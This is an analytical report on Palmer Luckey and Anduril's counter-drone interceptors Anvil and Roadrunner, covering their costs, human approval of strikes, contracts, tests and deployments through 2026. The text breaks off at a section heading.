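# Palmer Luckey on Counter-Drone Defense: Anvil, Roadrunner and Drone Swarms

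## The cheap-drone problem and Anduril's first interceptor, Anvil (2017–2023)

Palmer Luckey argues that large numbers of cheap drones defeat air defenses built on expensive missiles. His answer is interceptors that operate mostly on their own, so that a few people can run many of them. Luckey sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook for $2 billion in 2014, when he was 21, and co-founded the weapons company Anduril Industries in 2017. He told the Hoover Institution (2026) that Anduril develops products with its own money and then sells them to the government.

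The military calls this field counter-UAS, short for defense against uncrewed aircraft systems. It covers detecting, tracking, identifying and stopping drones. Anduril started with the first three. In 2019 it unveiled its first weapon, a small drone meant to stop other drones by ramming them. Anduril first called it the Interceptor and later named it Anvil.

### Sizes, numbers and costs

Since 2008, the Pentagon has sorted drones into five groups, largely by weight and speed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Group 1 drones weigh up to 20 pounds and include hobbyist quadcopters. Group 2 drones weigh 21 to 55 pounds. Group 3 drones are heavier than that but weigh less than 1,320 pounds. They include the Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that explodes at its target. Russia now builds Shaheds too. Anvil is a weapon against Groups 1 and 2.

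The number of drones matters as well as their size. In a mass raid, many drones attack without coordinating, and the defender's problem is mostly launching enough interceptors soon enough. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities, with dozens to hundreds of Shaheds in a night, are large enough to overwhelm a defense even without coordination. A swarm is a set of drones that coordinate in flight, and it could also change its tactics as it takes losses. The War Zone's *The U.S. Military Is Buying These Small Interceptor Drones*, from October 2019, repeats a 2017 prediction by the site's Tyler Rogoway that probably only a defending swarm could stop an attacking one.

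A defender can stop a drone by physical force (kinetic defeat) or by other means, such as jamming its radio or navigation signals (non-kinetic defeat). Jamming usually cuts the link between the drone and its pilot, which may make the drone fall or fly back to where it started. US Marines brought down two Iranian drones in the Strait of Hormuz this way in 2019. But a drone that steers itself does not need the link, so jamming may have little effect on it.

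Weapons also differ in the role people play in a strike. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot strike until a person approves that strike, while one with a human on the loop proceeds by itself as a person watches and can cancel.

The last term, cost exchange, compares what the defender spends to stop a weapon with what the attacker spent on it. The standard example is the Shahed against the Patriot, the main US long-range air defense missile system. The newest Patriot interceptor cost about $5.2 million in the US Army's budget request for 2024, according to The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*. Estimates for a Shahed run from $40,000 to $80,000, according to Defence Blog's *Anduril founder calls Ukraine’s drone interceptor output extraordinary*. At one missile per drone, the defender spends about 65 to 130 times as much as the attacker. A raid of 100 Shaheds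 would cost Russia $4 million to $8 million, and stopping them all with Patriots would cost about $520 million.

That ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Spending $5.2 million to save a power station may be a good trade once, but repeated attacks use up the missiles. Luckey has complained that existing defenses are very expensive and have "very limited magazine depth". Trae Stephens, another co-founder and Anduril's executive chairman, made the same case in Fox Business' *Anduril’s ‘hunter-killer’ drone strategy targets low-cost Iranian threats without high price tags*. He objected to the use of $2 million interceptors, which cost 25 to 50 times as much as a Shahed.

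### From watching drones to ramming them

Anduril's first contract, in 2017, was for surveillance technology on the US border with Mexico. The company's Sentry towers carry a radar, cameras and onboard computers. Software called Lattice merges the sensor data into one picture and directs Anduril's equipment. *Inside the startup that is building AI-powered military technology* (Ward and Sottile, 2019) gives a first-hand account of a demonstration in which the towers detected movement, turned a camera toward it and classified what they had found as a person, an animal or a vehicle. One technician ran the whole system. The Marine Corps paid $13.5 million to put Anduril's equipment on bases in Japan and the United States.

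The towers could also detect drones, which created a demand Anduril could not yet meet. Luckey recalled in 2023 that customers liked being able to detect drones but said "we need to be able to do something about them". The drones were mostly small. Islamic State militants were using them to drop bombs, and in December 2018 reported drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport near London, though some people later doubted that any drone had been there.

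The idea of ramming drones came out of a weekend at the office in early 2019, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Tech’s Most Controversial Startup Now Makes Attack Drones*. Luckey, the engineer Jason Levin and a few colleagues built a rough prototype that hit its target some of the time, filmed a successful hit on a phone and sent the video to contacts at the Pentagon. The military ordered a handful of the interceptors.

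Luckey dismissed the alternatives. "All the soft kill systems are a waste of time," he told the magazine, meaning jammers and other methods that disable a drone without destroying it. In its launch announcement, Anduril made the milder claim that radio-based defenses were "already becoming obsolete" as consumer drones improved. By December 2021, Luckey had softened his position. In remarks that Acquisition Talk's *Palmer Luckey on rapidly fielding counter UAS* (2021) reproduces, he praised Anduril's system because it could jam satellite navigation and communications and take over hostile drones as well as ram them. His later view seems sounder, since jamming still works on many drones and the system that the Marine Corps first installed at five of its bases used only non-kinetic means.

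### One engagement, step by step

Anduril and the Marine Corps have described how Anvil works in enough detail to follow an attack from start to finish.

1. A Sentry tower, or another radar or passive sensor, detects an object in the air and starts to track it.
2. Lattice combines the tracks from different sensors, classifies the object and alerts an operator. It also suggests ways to stop it, as C4ISRNet's *US Special Operations Command picks Anduril to lead counter-drone integration work* explains.
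3. The track receives the label "hostile". In the launch announcement by Anduril (2019), a human operator verifies the target.
4. The operator gives the command to intercept.
5. Anvil chases the target by itself, using its own daylight and infrared cameras.
6. It rams the target from below.

In the demonstration Bloomberg Businessweek saw in July 2019, the target was a $300 hobby drone hovering about 100 feet up. Anvil climbed to about 20 feet beneath it and waited. When a prompt to authorize the attack appeared on a laptop, Levin tapped a button, and Anvil steered itself upward and struck the drone at 100 miles an hour. If the target had stayed in the air, Anvil could have circled back on its own for a second and third attempt.

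Anvil is built to ram other drones. It weighs about as much as a bowling ball. Its battery and motors suit short bursts of speed, and its propellers face downward so that its upper side can take the impact, as PetaPixel's *Watch Anduril’s Battering-Ram Drone Knock Other Drones Out of the Sky* (2019) explains, drawing on reporting by The Verge.

Detection, tracking, classification, pursuit and the collision are all automatic, while a person confirms the target and approves the attack. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) describes the same division: the drone tracks autonomously and intercepts "with human operator command". Both keep a human in the loop, but descriptions of Anvil differ on when the approval comes. In Anduril's 2019 announcement, the operator verifies the target and launches, and the drone does the rest. In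 the July demonstration, and in the product text on distributor Noble's *Anvil Autonomous C-UAS Kinetic Defeat*, Anvil flies out to the target before the person decides. The second arrangement takes longer but is safer, because Anvil sends back close-range video before anyone commits to a strike.

The design fits awkwardly with Luckey's larger argument because approving each target takes time. This is no burden when a single quadcopter flies over a base, but a raid of 50 drones would require 50 decisions in a few minutes, and a crew of one or two might well become the bottleneck. In 2019, Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, worried about the obvious solution, dropping the approval. She told Bloomberg Businessweek that Anduril had "opened the so-called Pandora's box" and that such technologies are rarely used as their makers intend.

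The cost exchange depends partly on whether Anvil survives its own attack, and the 2019 accounts differ. In July, Anvil and its target both tumbled to the ground, but Anvil later landed undamaged in front of Ward and Sottile. Luckey wrote on Twitter that Anvil "almost always survives and returns to base", but that planners should assume one interceptor per target. That rule is sensible, and it means buyers should not count on reuse.

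### The unveiling, and the dispute over who was first

Anduril announced the weapon on October 3, 2019, with footage of it knocking a quadcopter out of the air. Luckey emphasized speed and automation more than cost that day. According to FlightGlobal's *Anduril unveils drone-smashing Interceptor UAV*, he wrote that the best answer to fast drones with hostile human pilots was "even faster drones piloted by AI". The company claimed a near-perfect success rate, but the published demonstrations involved slow or hovering consumer drones, which are among the easiest targets.

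On June 8, 2026, Luckey wrote that Anduril was, as far as he knew, the first company to build and ship "the science fiction staple of drone that runs into another drone". In the same thread, he praised Ukraine's output of such weapons. Critics pointed to Raytheon's Coyote, which the US Army had fielded by mid-2019. Luckey replied that radar-guided missiles that explode are a different category.

The dates support the critics, or at least do not support Luckey. Raytheon announced on June 18, 2019, in *US Army deploys Howler counter-UAS capability into the battlefield*, that the Army had declared Howler ready for initial use. Howler pairs a truck-mounted radar with Coyotes. Anduril had begun shipping its own interceptors earlier in 2019, so the two systems reached soldiers within months of each other. The Army had announced its purchase of Howler in 2018, before Anvil existed.

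Luckey's word "missile" also poorly describes the Coyote of 2019. That model, the Block 1B, was a small expendable drone launched from a tube. The radar pointed it toward the target, but it carried its own seeker, and it destroyed drones "in kamikaze fashion", as the Arizona Daily Star put it. "Missile" fits its successor, the Block 2, much better. Janes' *US Army approves Raytheon’s Coyote Block 2 C-UAS for foreign sales* calls the Block 2 a rail-launched surface-to-air missile, but Hughes's *Raytheon set to deliver new CUAS capability to US Army* says deliveries were due only in the second quarter of 2020, after Anvil's unveiling.

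The difference in warheads is a better defense of Luckey's claim, since both Coyotes carried explosives and the original Anvil destroyed its target by collision alone. The Coyote therefore does not refute the claim that Anduril was first to ship a drone that kills purely by ramming, though the broader claim that Anduril shipped the first interceptor drone is almost certainly false. Even the narrow claim rests on nobody having found an earlier example, in a business where much of the work is secret. Fortune (2024) made the more cautious claim that Anduril was "one of the first startups" to concentrate on the drone threat.

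### Early customers and the 2022 contract

Anduril said that by October 2019 it had sent dozens of interceptors to military clients in the United States and Britain, had hundreds more in production, and had signed a contract to deploy them overseas in conflict zones. It declined to give details. The company also said it had a contract with Britain's Royal Marines, but its purpose is unclear. The War Zone searched the federal procurement database that month and found two Anduril contracts, neither of which seemed to concern counter-drone work. Secrecy or unusual contract types could explain the discrepancy.

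Luckey told a fuller story at the Reagan National Defense Forum in 2021. He said Anduril had entered a trial against rival systems, most of them assembled from different vendors' parts, and learned at short notice that much of the testing would happen at night. Anduril had tested its own system mostly by day. By his account, the system still "knocked everything out of the sky", and soldiers who were under drone attack at an undisclosed location asked how soon they could have it. Luckey estimated 18 months at best, but it took eight or nine. He did not name the trial or its organizer, so the story is hard to check.

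Firmer evidence of demand came in January 2022, when US Special Operations Command chose Anduril from 12 bidders to run its counter-drone work for ten years. Headlines valued the contract at $1 billion, but that figure was a rounded ceiling of $967.6 million, and the command committed only about $1.1 million when it awarded the contract. Spending can fall far below a ceiling. Acquisition Talk had noted a month earlier that a different Anduril contract, with a ceiling of $950 million, had so far brought the company $3,800. The counter-drone contract, however, reached its ceiling. HigherGov's *H9240222D0001*, a compilation of federal records on that contract, puts the funds committed by July 2025 at roughly $1 billion, slightly over the original limit.

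The contract made Anduril the systems integration partner, responsible for choosing sensors and weapons, connecting them and keeping them up to date. Many of those products come from other companies. Slides from U.S. Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) describe the command's approach as "sensor and effector agnostic", where an effector is whatever stops the drone. The contract is good evidence that a demanding customer valued Lattice and Anduril's ability to make different products work together. It was not a billion-dollar order for Anvil, and how much of the money went to ramming drones is not public.

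### Anvil-M: why ramming was not enough

In October 2023 Anduril introduced Anvil-M, an explosive version of Anvil with a munition and a fire-control module that arms and detonates it. Demarest (2023), in *Anduril unveils Anvil-M counter-drone kit that can defeat smaller UAS*, contrasts it with the original, which rams target drones. Anvil-M works by "detonating near them", according to Defense Daily. It launches from the same container, the Launch Box, which can sit anywhere on a base and be triggered remotely by an operator at any hour.

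Anduril (2023) wrote that combat experience and customer feedback had led it to a version that could "more reliably and effectively" defeat the faster and more advanced drones in Group 2. The company did not publish hit rates for either version, but the targets' speed and weight probably explain the change. Ramming requires contact, and a faster target leaves less room for error, while an explosion can still work after a near miss. A Group 2 drone can also weigh several times as much as the interceptor, so it may survive a collision that would break a hobby quadcopter.

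Because Anvil-M explodes, it can't be reused after a successful shot, which eliminates whatever savings reuse offered. The defender is also setting off explosives above its own base. Luckey later distinguished drones that ram their targets from weapons that explode, and Anvil-M belongs with the Coyote in the second group.

The warhead did not make Anvil suitable for the larger drones in the Patriot cost comparison. In 2019 Luckey had imagined customers who wanted to stop an ultralight aircraft, a helicopter or a cruise missile, and Anduril was already building prototypes for larger targets. In 2023 both versions of Anvil were still weapons against drones of 55 pounds or less. A Shahed is far heavier and needs a bigger, faster interceptor. By the time Anvil-M appeared, Anduril had spent well over a year developing one with jet engines.

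## Roadrunner and the argument for reusable, autonomous interceptors (2023–2024)

Anduril unveiled its jet-powered interceptor, Roadrunner, on December 1, 2023. In the days before, Luckey and Christian Brose, the company's chief strategy officer, told reporters why they thought the military needed it. Defense One's *Anduril unveils jet-powered interceptor designed to down enemy drones, missiles* reported that Luckey saw no reason why there could not be 100,000 Roadrunners "just sitting around all over the world", with "a very small number of people managing all of them".

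### The case against existing defenses

Most of the reasoning came from Brose. According to Defense Daily, he said that when Anduril first looked at future air defense, the immediate worry was small quadcopters or ballistic missiles. He came to expect threats between those two extremes, cheap, mass-produced drones and cruise missiles like the Shahed. He gave several independent reasons for thinking existing defenses would struggle with them.

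Missiles were too expensive and too few. Brose wanted the United States to have as many Patriots as it could build, but he thought it impractical to put a battery at every site that drones could now reach. He preferred to save the missiles for more sophisticated threats. FlightGlobal added that manufacturers can produce only limited numbers of such missiles. Price is the strongest part of the case, because the gap between a Patriot and a Shahed is so wide that no plausible error in the estimates would close it.

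Brose also argued that jammers were becoming less effective because more drones were flying autonomous missions. That is a good reason to want other defenses, but Anduril was selling jammers too. Anduril says its Pulsar units, which use machine learning to identify and counter threats through their radio signals, had been in use in several regions since August 2023, three months before Brose spoke. The company evidently thought jamming still worked on enough drones for jammers to be worth buying.

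Brose said there was "still a lot of work to go" before lasers and other directed-energy weapons became useful in operations, and that attackers would find ways to counter them. The War Zone added that a laser can engage only one target at a time, that bad weather and smoke weaken it, and that microwave weapons might deal with more targets at once but have drawbacks of their own. Brose's premise about directed energy seems the most likely of his premises to go out of date, since it describes the state of a technology in 2023.

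Brose's last premise was that the military could not answer a growing number of drones "simply by throwing more people and more money at the problem". Existing air defenses already need large crews, partly because connecting different systems takes so much manual work. He thought the interceptors themselves had to do more of the work. But he put Anduril at the very beginning of that effort, saying "I would not overstate it by any means" in DefenseScoop's *Anduril develops new Roadrunner drones that it says can perform air defense*. Interceptors that cooperate with one another were still to come.

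Luckey's stated claim was fairly modest. He said the Pentagon's requirements for air defense missed the qualities that mattered most: autonomy, reusability and low cost. He did not say that only autonomous weapons could work, and he expected Roadrunner to operate alongside Patriot. Even his claim about 100,000 Roadrunners was about what was possible, and mostly about whether a small staff could keep a huge number of idle weapons ready. Brose's caution was about directing hundreds of them at once in a battle, which is much harder.

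### The aircraft and its box

Roadrunner is a small jet, about five feet tall, that takes off and lands vertically. It waits in a climate-controlled container called a Nest, which resembles an oversized refrigerator. According to Luckey, the Nest checks the aircraft's condition and keeps it ready for months without a visit from a mechanic. He compared its function to that of a hangar maintenance crew. Four Nests fit on a standard military air-cargo pallet.

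Two turbojets push Roadrunner to what Anduril calls high subsonic speed and steer it by redirecting their thrust. Anduril developed the engines itself after failing to find any with the right size, cost and performance. Luckey said the engines go from cold to launch in seconds.

A radar or a Sentry tower first directs Roadrunner toward a target, either through Lattice or through another company's air defense system. Roadrunner's own sensors then find the target, and its onboard computer calculates an intercept path. The armed version, Roadrunner-M, carries a warhead that explodes near the target and destroys the interceptor as well. If the operator calls off the attack, Roadrunner flies back, unfolds four legs and lands on its tail. Luckey said a crew could refuel and relaunch it within a couple of minutes, and that some Roadrunners had already flown dozens of times.

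Anduril kept Roadrunner's range, top speed and warhead size secret. Parsch (2025), in *Anduril Roadrunner*, an entry in a reference directory of US missiles, found no public figures for its range or for how long it can loiter. In its announcement, reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology as *Anduril Debuts Twin-Jet Autonomous Aircraft for Combatting Aerial Threats*, Anduril claimed three times the warhead capacity, ten times the one-way range and three times the maneuverability of "similar offerings on the market". It did not name those offerings, so nobody can check the claims. Raytheon's Coyote Block 2 is the most likely candidate, since Luckey called it a competitor and said Roadrunner's name was a joke mocking it.

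Luckey said Roadrunner could attack targets ranging from the Shahed, which he described as "kind of at the low end," to the Pentagon's two heaviest classes of drone, Groups 4 and 5, and full-size crewed aircraft. This versatility probably makes Roadrunner more expensive than a weapon built only to catch Shaheds. Brose conceded that Roadrunner-M might cost more than other counter-drone systems, according to a C4ISRNET report that ORAC (2023) reposted on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. But he argued that it covered more threats and was still far cheaper than a Patriot.

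### "Launch without regret"

A crew can't get an ordinary missile back after firing it, so the crew has a reason to wait until it is sure of the target, which gets closer in the meantime. Brose said Roadrunner would let an operator "launch without regret". The operator can launch a Roadrunner when a sensor picks up anything suspicious, take a closer look with the Roadrunner's cameras and other sensors, and then order a strike or bring it back.

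In Breaking Defense (2023), Luckey described launching many interceptors "preemptively and speculatively", using up only as many as the threat required and recovering the rest. Anduril compared this to scrambling fighter jets without needing an airfield.

Iran's 358, a loitering interceptor that Houthi forces in Yemen have used, already existed and also circles in search of aircraft, but it cannot return. Brose was "pretty sure" that Roadrunner was the first recoverable weapon, which is hard to reconcile with Luckey's 2019 statement that Anvil usually survived its own attacks and returned to base. By late 2024 Anduril was calling Roadrunner the "first recoverable explosive weapon", a narrower claim that avoids this conflict.

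### The Nevada demonstration

Bloomberg watched a Roadrunner-M fly in November 2023 at Jackass Flats, near the Nevada National Security Site, and The War Zone relayed its account. A Sentry tower detected a target drone and sent the drone's speed and course to Lattice. The test pilot looked at images of the drone, marked it as hostile by hand and launched the Roadrunner-M, which flew toward the target and sent back images and data. The pilot then ordered it to engage.

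A proximity sensor on the Roadrunner-M registered that the aircraft had come close enough to count as a successful intercept, and Lattice displayed the result. Anduril avoided an explosion so that the aircraft could return and demonstrate its landing.

A person labeled the target and ordered both the launch and the attack, so there was a human in the loop. Parsch likewise says that Roadrunner-M attacks by itself once an operator gives the command. The demonstration is decent evidence that the tracking, pursuit and landing worked together against one target, but it does not show whether the warhead works. As evidence for the warhead, Anduril released a video of a Roadrunner-M destroying a jet-powered Group 3 drone. Luckey also said there had been many live-fire flights, though he gave no hit rate.

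Anduril claimed that a single operator could launch and supervise multiple squadrons of Roadrunners. But if each target required three decisions, as in Nevada, the operator would be even more of a bottleneck in a large raid than with Anvil, unless the software allowed some of those decisions to be made in batches. Reuse helps because the operator can launch a Roadrunner quickly, knowing it can be called back, but an order to strike is irreversible.

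### What reuse saves

Luckey put Roadrunner's price in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". That is probably less than the price of a Stinger, a single-use, short-range missile that one soldier can carry, which costs about $400,000. Anduril has described the cost of reusing a Roadrunner only as "near-zero".

To illustrate the effect of reuse, suppose a Roadrunner costs $200,000, a flight that ends in a landing costs $2,000 in fuel and checks, and a single-use rival costs $100,000. The rival's price is a guess, but a reasonable one for a small drone. In the Los Angeles Times article *This new AI-powered drone is both a bomb and a boomerang*, Luckey said that Anduril's single-use ALTIUS attack drones cost less than $100,000 each.

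If a share *p* of launches ends in a strike, the average Roadrunner launch costs

200,000 × *p* + 2,000 × (1 − *p*) dollars.

Roadrunner's average cost per launch equals the rival's $100,000 when *p*, the share of launches that end in a strike, is 98,000 ÷ 198,000, or about 49.5%. Roadrunner is cheaper only below that share.

| Launches ending in a strike | Average cost of a Roadrunner launch | Cost of a single-use launch |
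|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11,900 | $100,000 |
| 25% | $51,500 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $101,000 | $100,000 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Raising the cost of a returned flight from $2,000 to $20,000 lowers the break-even point only to 44%. The price of the competing single-use interceptor matters much more. Against a $50,000 interceptor, Roadrunner would be cheaper only if fewer than about a quarter of its launches ended in a strike.

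If a base launches at 100 suspicious radar contacts over a few months and five turn out to be hostile drones, Roadrunners would cost about $1.2 million and the single-use rivals $10 million. Reuse also saves money when a crew launches more interceptors than it needs. If the crew sends three at each target to be safe and the first always succeeds, two out of three Roadrunners return.

If 100 real Shaheds arrive in one night and each takes one interceptor to stop, no Roadrunner returns, and the defender pays $20 million instead of $10 million. Reuse saves nothing in that raid. The outcome depends on the interceptors' purchase price and how many are ready, which also limit a defense built on missiles. Reuse would help somewhat if the raid included harmless decoys and Roadrunner's sensors could identify them in time.

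The comparison overstates Roadrunner's advantage in one respect. A crew with single-use interceptors would wait and look before firing, rather than fire at each of the 100 suspicious contacts, so it would spend much less than $10 million. Roadrunner would then mostly offer the crew time, which may be worth more than the money but is harder to price. The comparison also understates Roadrunner's advantage, since a $100,000 rival might be unable to catch a cruise missile at all.

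At $200,000, a Roadrunner costs 2.5 to 5 times as much as a Shahed. That ratio is far better than Patriot's, but the attacker still spends less than the defender. Brose compared Roadrunner with attack drones that cost "a few hundred thousand dollars", against which it roughly breaks even. Luckey expected production to close the gap. He said that everything expensive in Roadrunner gets cheaper in large quantities, and Anduril had hired a former Tesla manager to run its manufacturing. The price would have to fall by 60% to match even an $80,000 Shahed.

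### Who bought it

Luckey said in 2023 that Roadrunner had a US government customer he could not name. 404 Media reported that a quick search of public records identified the likely customer as US Special Operations Command, which already had a ten-year counter-drone contract with Anduril. The command paid $12.5 million for Roadrunner hardware in December 2022 and requested $19.15 million in its 2024 budget to speed up development, testing and assessment of a "Roadrunner Group3 interceptor".

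These records qualify two of Anduril's claims. The company said it had developed Roadrunner with its own money. That may well be true of the early work, but a customer was buying hardware a year before the unveiling and soon sought public funds for further development. The command also described Roadrunner as a weapon against Group 3 drones, the Shahed's class, and its description did not mention the full-size aircraft Luckey had named as targets.

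A much larger order followed in October 2024. C4ISRNET's *Anduril lands $250 million Pentagon contract for drone defense system* (2024) reported that the Pentagon would buy 500 Roadrunners, along with Pulsar jammers, for delivery through the end of 2025. Anduril said the number was more than 500, but would not name the customer or confirm whether the order came under the Special Operations contract. The War Zone's *Anduril’s Roadrunner Drone Hunting Drone Gets Expanded Order From Pentagon* reported that the $250 million was about two and a half times what the Pentagon had previously spent on both products.

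The order can't confirm Luckey's price because the $250 million covered jammers as well as 500 Roadrunners, and Anduril did not publish the split. Dividing the full amount by 500 gives $500,000 per Roadrunner, but if each one cost $200,000, all 500 would cost only $100 million. The order does show that the buyer wanted jammers and interceptors together, which fits Anduril's product range better than the idea that jamming was obsolete.

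Anduril also said that Roadrunner had been deployed for "Combat Evaluation" since January 2024, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Air Defense Production*. The company later called it "combat-validated". When The War Zone asked where the systems had been and what action they had seen, Anduril could not say. The customer presumably liked Roadrunner, since it ordered hundreds more after trying it. But evaluation in a combat zone need not include shooting anything down, and nothing Anduril released in 2024 established that Roadrunner had done so.

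Luckey's 100,000 Roadrunners remained very far off. The 2024 order covered about half of one percent of that number. At $200,000 each, all 100,000 would cost $20 billion, not including Nests, radars or crews.

### The OpenAI partnership

On December 4, 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced that they would work together on drone defense. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). In Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), an Anduril spokesperson said that adding OpenAI's tools to Lattice would help operators assess threats "more quickly and accurately". The companies did not disclose financial terms.

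The partnership addressed a weakness in the case for Roadrunner, the time an operator needs to judge each target. A model that sorted the incoming data and summarized the evidence could shorten that time, but the operator would also depend more on the model to know what was in the sky. Defense One noted that some researchers had warned about the accuracy of such models in military settings.

Some OpenAI employees objected and asked how the company would keep its technology from being used against crewed aircraft, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* (2024). OpenAI's leaders answered that the work concerned defensive systems only. This did not fully address the objection, since a defensive weapon can shoot down a crewed aircraft. The joint announcement, published in ASDNews as *Anduril Partners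 with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), lists "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats, and Luckey had advertised Roadrunner-M as able to destroy full-size aircraft.

There is little public evidence of what the partnership has produced. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that under a separate agreement with the Pentagon the company would limit its models to cloud computing and keep them off "edge systems", a category that could include drones, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). Lattice might still be able to consult a model in the cloud, but the limit would seem to rule out running one aboard an interceptor. After that agreement, an MIT Technology Review article on the US conflict with Iran still treated counter-drone work with Anduril as a potential use of OpenAI's models, according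 to daily.dev's summary, *Where OpenAI's technology could show up in Iran*.

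## Deployments, orders and test failures (2025–2026)

In 2025 and 2026 the US military made Anvil part of its plans for defending bases and began to install Roadrunner on warships. Most of the public evidence about the two weapons consists of orders and installations, which show that customers want them but not that they can hit their targets. Anvil has also been tested in several military trials, which are better evidence. Neither weapon appears to have a publicly confirmed kill in combat.

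### Anvil on American bases

On March 7, 2025, the Marine Corps hired Anduril to produce, install and maintain a system that protects bases from Group 1 and 2 drones. In May 2026, Marine Corps Systems Command reported that five bases had the system and that the command planned to bring the total to 34 by fiscal year 2033, or about four more a year.

Those five bases started without Anvil. Deidre Hooks, who manages the product for the Marine Corps, said the system had so far "deterred drones flying in restricted airspace by using non-kinetic capability". Her statement is decent evidence that Anduril's sensors and electronic defenses work against real intruders, but not that ramming does. However, "deterred" could include drones that simply turned back.

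The Marine Corps demonstrated Anvil with the system on March 10, 2026, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where it destroyed "various" Group 1 and Group 2 drones. The Corps intends to add Anvil to its bases and is buying it together with Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's lead organization for counter-drone work. The Yuma result deserves more weight than Anduril's own videos because a customer vouched for it. The test also included Group 2 drones, the faster and heavier targets that Anduril built the explosive Anvil-M to stop. But the Corps did not say how many attempts it made, how many missed, or whether it used the ramming version or Anvil-M.

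Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, had tried Anvil six months earlier, in September 2025, at its Falcon Peak experiment at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Anvils intercepted "aggressor" drones in several demonstrations there, according to an Air Force photo caption by Stewart, in *Falcon Peak*. The Anvils belonged to a "fly-away kit", a set of counter-drone equipment that a crew can take to any base that needs it. Anduril, which sells the kit, claimed in a text published by Microwave Journal that the trial had shown its equipment met the command's requirements "in full". The command had a kit and a trained crew ready for use two months later.

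The caption describes one intruder at a time, which fits the domestic problem. Anduril cited more than 350 unauthorized drone flights over 100 military installations in 2024, an average of three or four per installation. A mass raid would be much harder to stop. Polygon Journal's *U.S. Steps Closer to Fielding Autonomous Drone İnterceptor*, an account of an evaluation at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, reports that a Launch Box holds two Anvils. Under Luckey's planning rule of one interceptor per target, a base would need 25 boxes to face 50 drones. At Minot, a person still had to authorize each strike.

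### The drone over a "strategic" site

The fly-away kit was used against drones within hours of the start of the US and Israeli offensive against Iran on February 28, 2026. Gen. Gregory Guillot, head of Northern Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in a written statement that a kit had "successfully detected and defeated" one or more small drones over a "strategic" US installation. Military Times reported that Guillot did not identify the installation and that the Pentagon's task force gave no specifics. No one offered evidence of a connection with Iran, though the timing suggests one.

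No public account shows that an Anvil was responsible for that defeat. The kit includes both Anvil and the Pulsar jammer, and "defeated" could refer to either. Jamming seems somewhat more likely, because the Marine Corps had used non-kinetic means against its own intruders, and Northern Command would have had little reason to hide the first successful ramming over an American base. This is a guess, and Anvil may well have done it.

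Guillot also told the committee that the military now defeated "about a quarter" of the drones it detected over its bases, up from almost none a year earlier. The figure covers all the military's equipment, not just Anduril's.

Eleven soldiers operate the kit, which seems like a lot for a defense meant to need few people. Presumably they also transport it, set it up and work in shifts, so an engagement may not take all eleven. Still, the crew size suggests that automating the pursuit removes only part of the labor.

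### Roadrunner at sea

Anduril has said since 2024 that Roadrunner was undergoing combat evaluation, but has not disclosed any results. The Navy provided the first detailed public plan for using it. In early 2025 Adm. Daryl Caudle, then head of US Fleet Forces Command, said that destroyers escorting the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford would carry Roadrunner and Raytheon's Coyote, "both specifically designed to go after UAVs". TWZ (formerly The War Zone) reported the remark in *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers*.

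The Navy's reason was its experience against Houthi forces in and around the Red Sea. Over 15 months, its ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 of the more capable SM-6s and about 20 other missiles at incoming weapons. At roughly $2.5 million each, the price given by TWZ, the SM-2s alone cost about $300 million. The same number of Roadrunners at $200,000 each would have cost $24 million. The real saving would have been smaller, because some of the targets were ballistic missiles that Roadrunner could not have stopped.

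On a ship, having more interceptors may matter more than their price. Vice Adm. Brendan McLane, who led the Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that crews defending themselves did not worry about the cost of a missile. They do have to worry about running out, because a destroyer has a fixed number of launch cells and cannot readily reload them at sea. Extra interceptors in their own launchers are therefore valuable almost regardless of cost.

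The first photographs, from the summer of 2025, showed USS Bainbridge and USS Winston S. Churchill carrying new launchers that closely resembled the Army's Coyote launchers, TWZ reported in *Coyote Loitering Drone Interceptors Have Arrived On U.S. Navy Destroyers*. TWZ could not see anything like Roadrunner's upright Nest on any of the Ford's destroyers, though the pictures of the third ship, USS Mitscher, were unclear.

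Everstine reported in *U.S. Navy Installs More Counter-UAS Systems On Destroyers* that by 2026 the Navy had installed the Coyote and Roadrunner systems on four destroyers, starting with Bainbridge. He wrote that the expansion followed "some real-world successes in the Middle East". Coyote is more likely than Roadrunner to have achieved these successes, because the Army had deployed Coyote in the Middle East, Africa and Europe and had used it in combat in at least some of those places. TWZ called Coyote "combat-proven" and described the details of Roadrunner's use as "limited".

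Secrecy could explain part of the difference. The known land-based users of Roadrunner are special operations forces, which rarely publicize their operations, and Anduril hinted to Sandboxx News that some Roadrunners might already be deployed in narrow circumstances. But Anduril advertises heavily, and a confirmed kill would be excellent advertising, yet none has been made public almost three years after the combat evaluation began. This does not prove that Roadrunner has failed in combat, but "combat-validated" remains Anduril's description of its own product.

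TWZ reports that a Coyote Block 2 costs roughly $100,000, so a $200,000 Roadrunner is cheaper per flight only if more than about half of its flights end in a landing. A ship that launches early at doubtful radar contacts might reach that share, but its Roadrunners would have to land on or near a moving vessel, which is harder than landing in the Nevada desert.

Anduril does seem able to build Roadrunners in quantity. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril Industries begins large-scale production of reusable Roadrunner interceptor drone* reported that the company announced large-scale production with a photograph of many finished aircraft. The photograph does not establish a production rate or a lower price.

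### The Oregon fire

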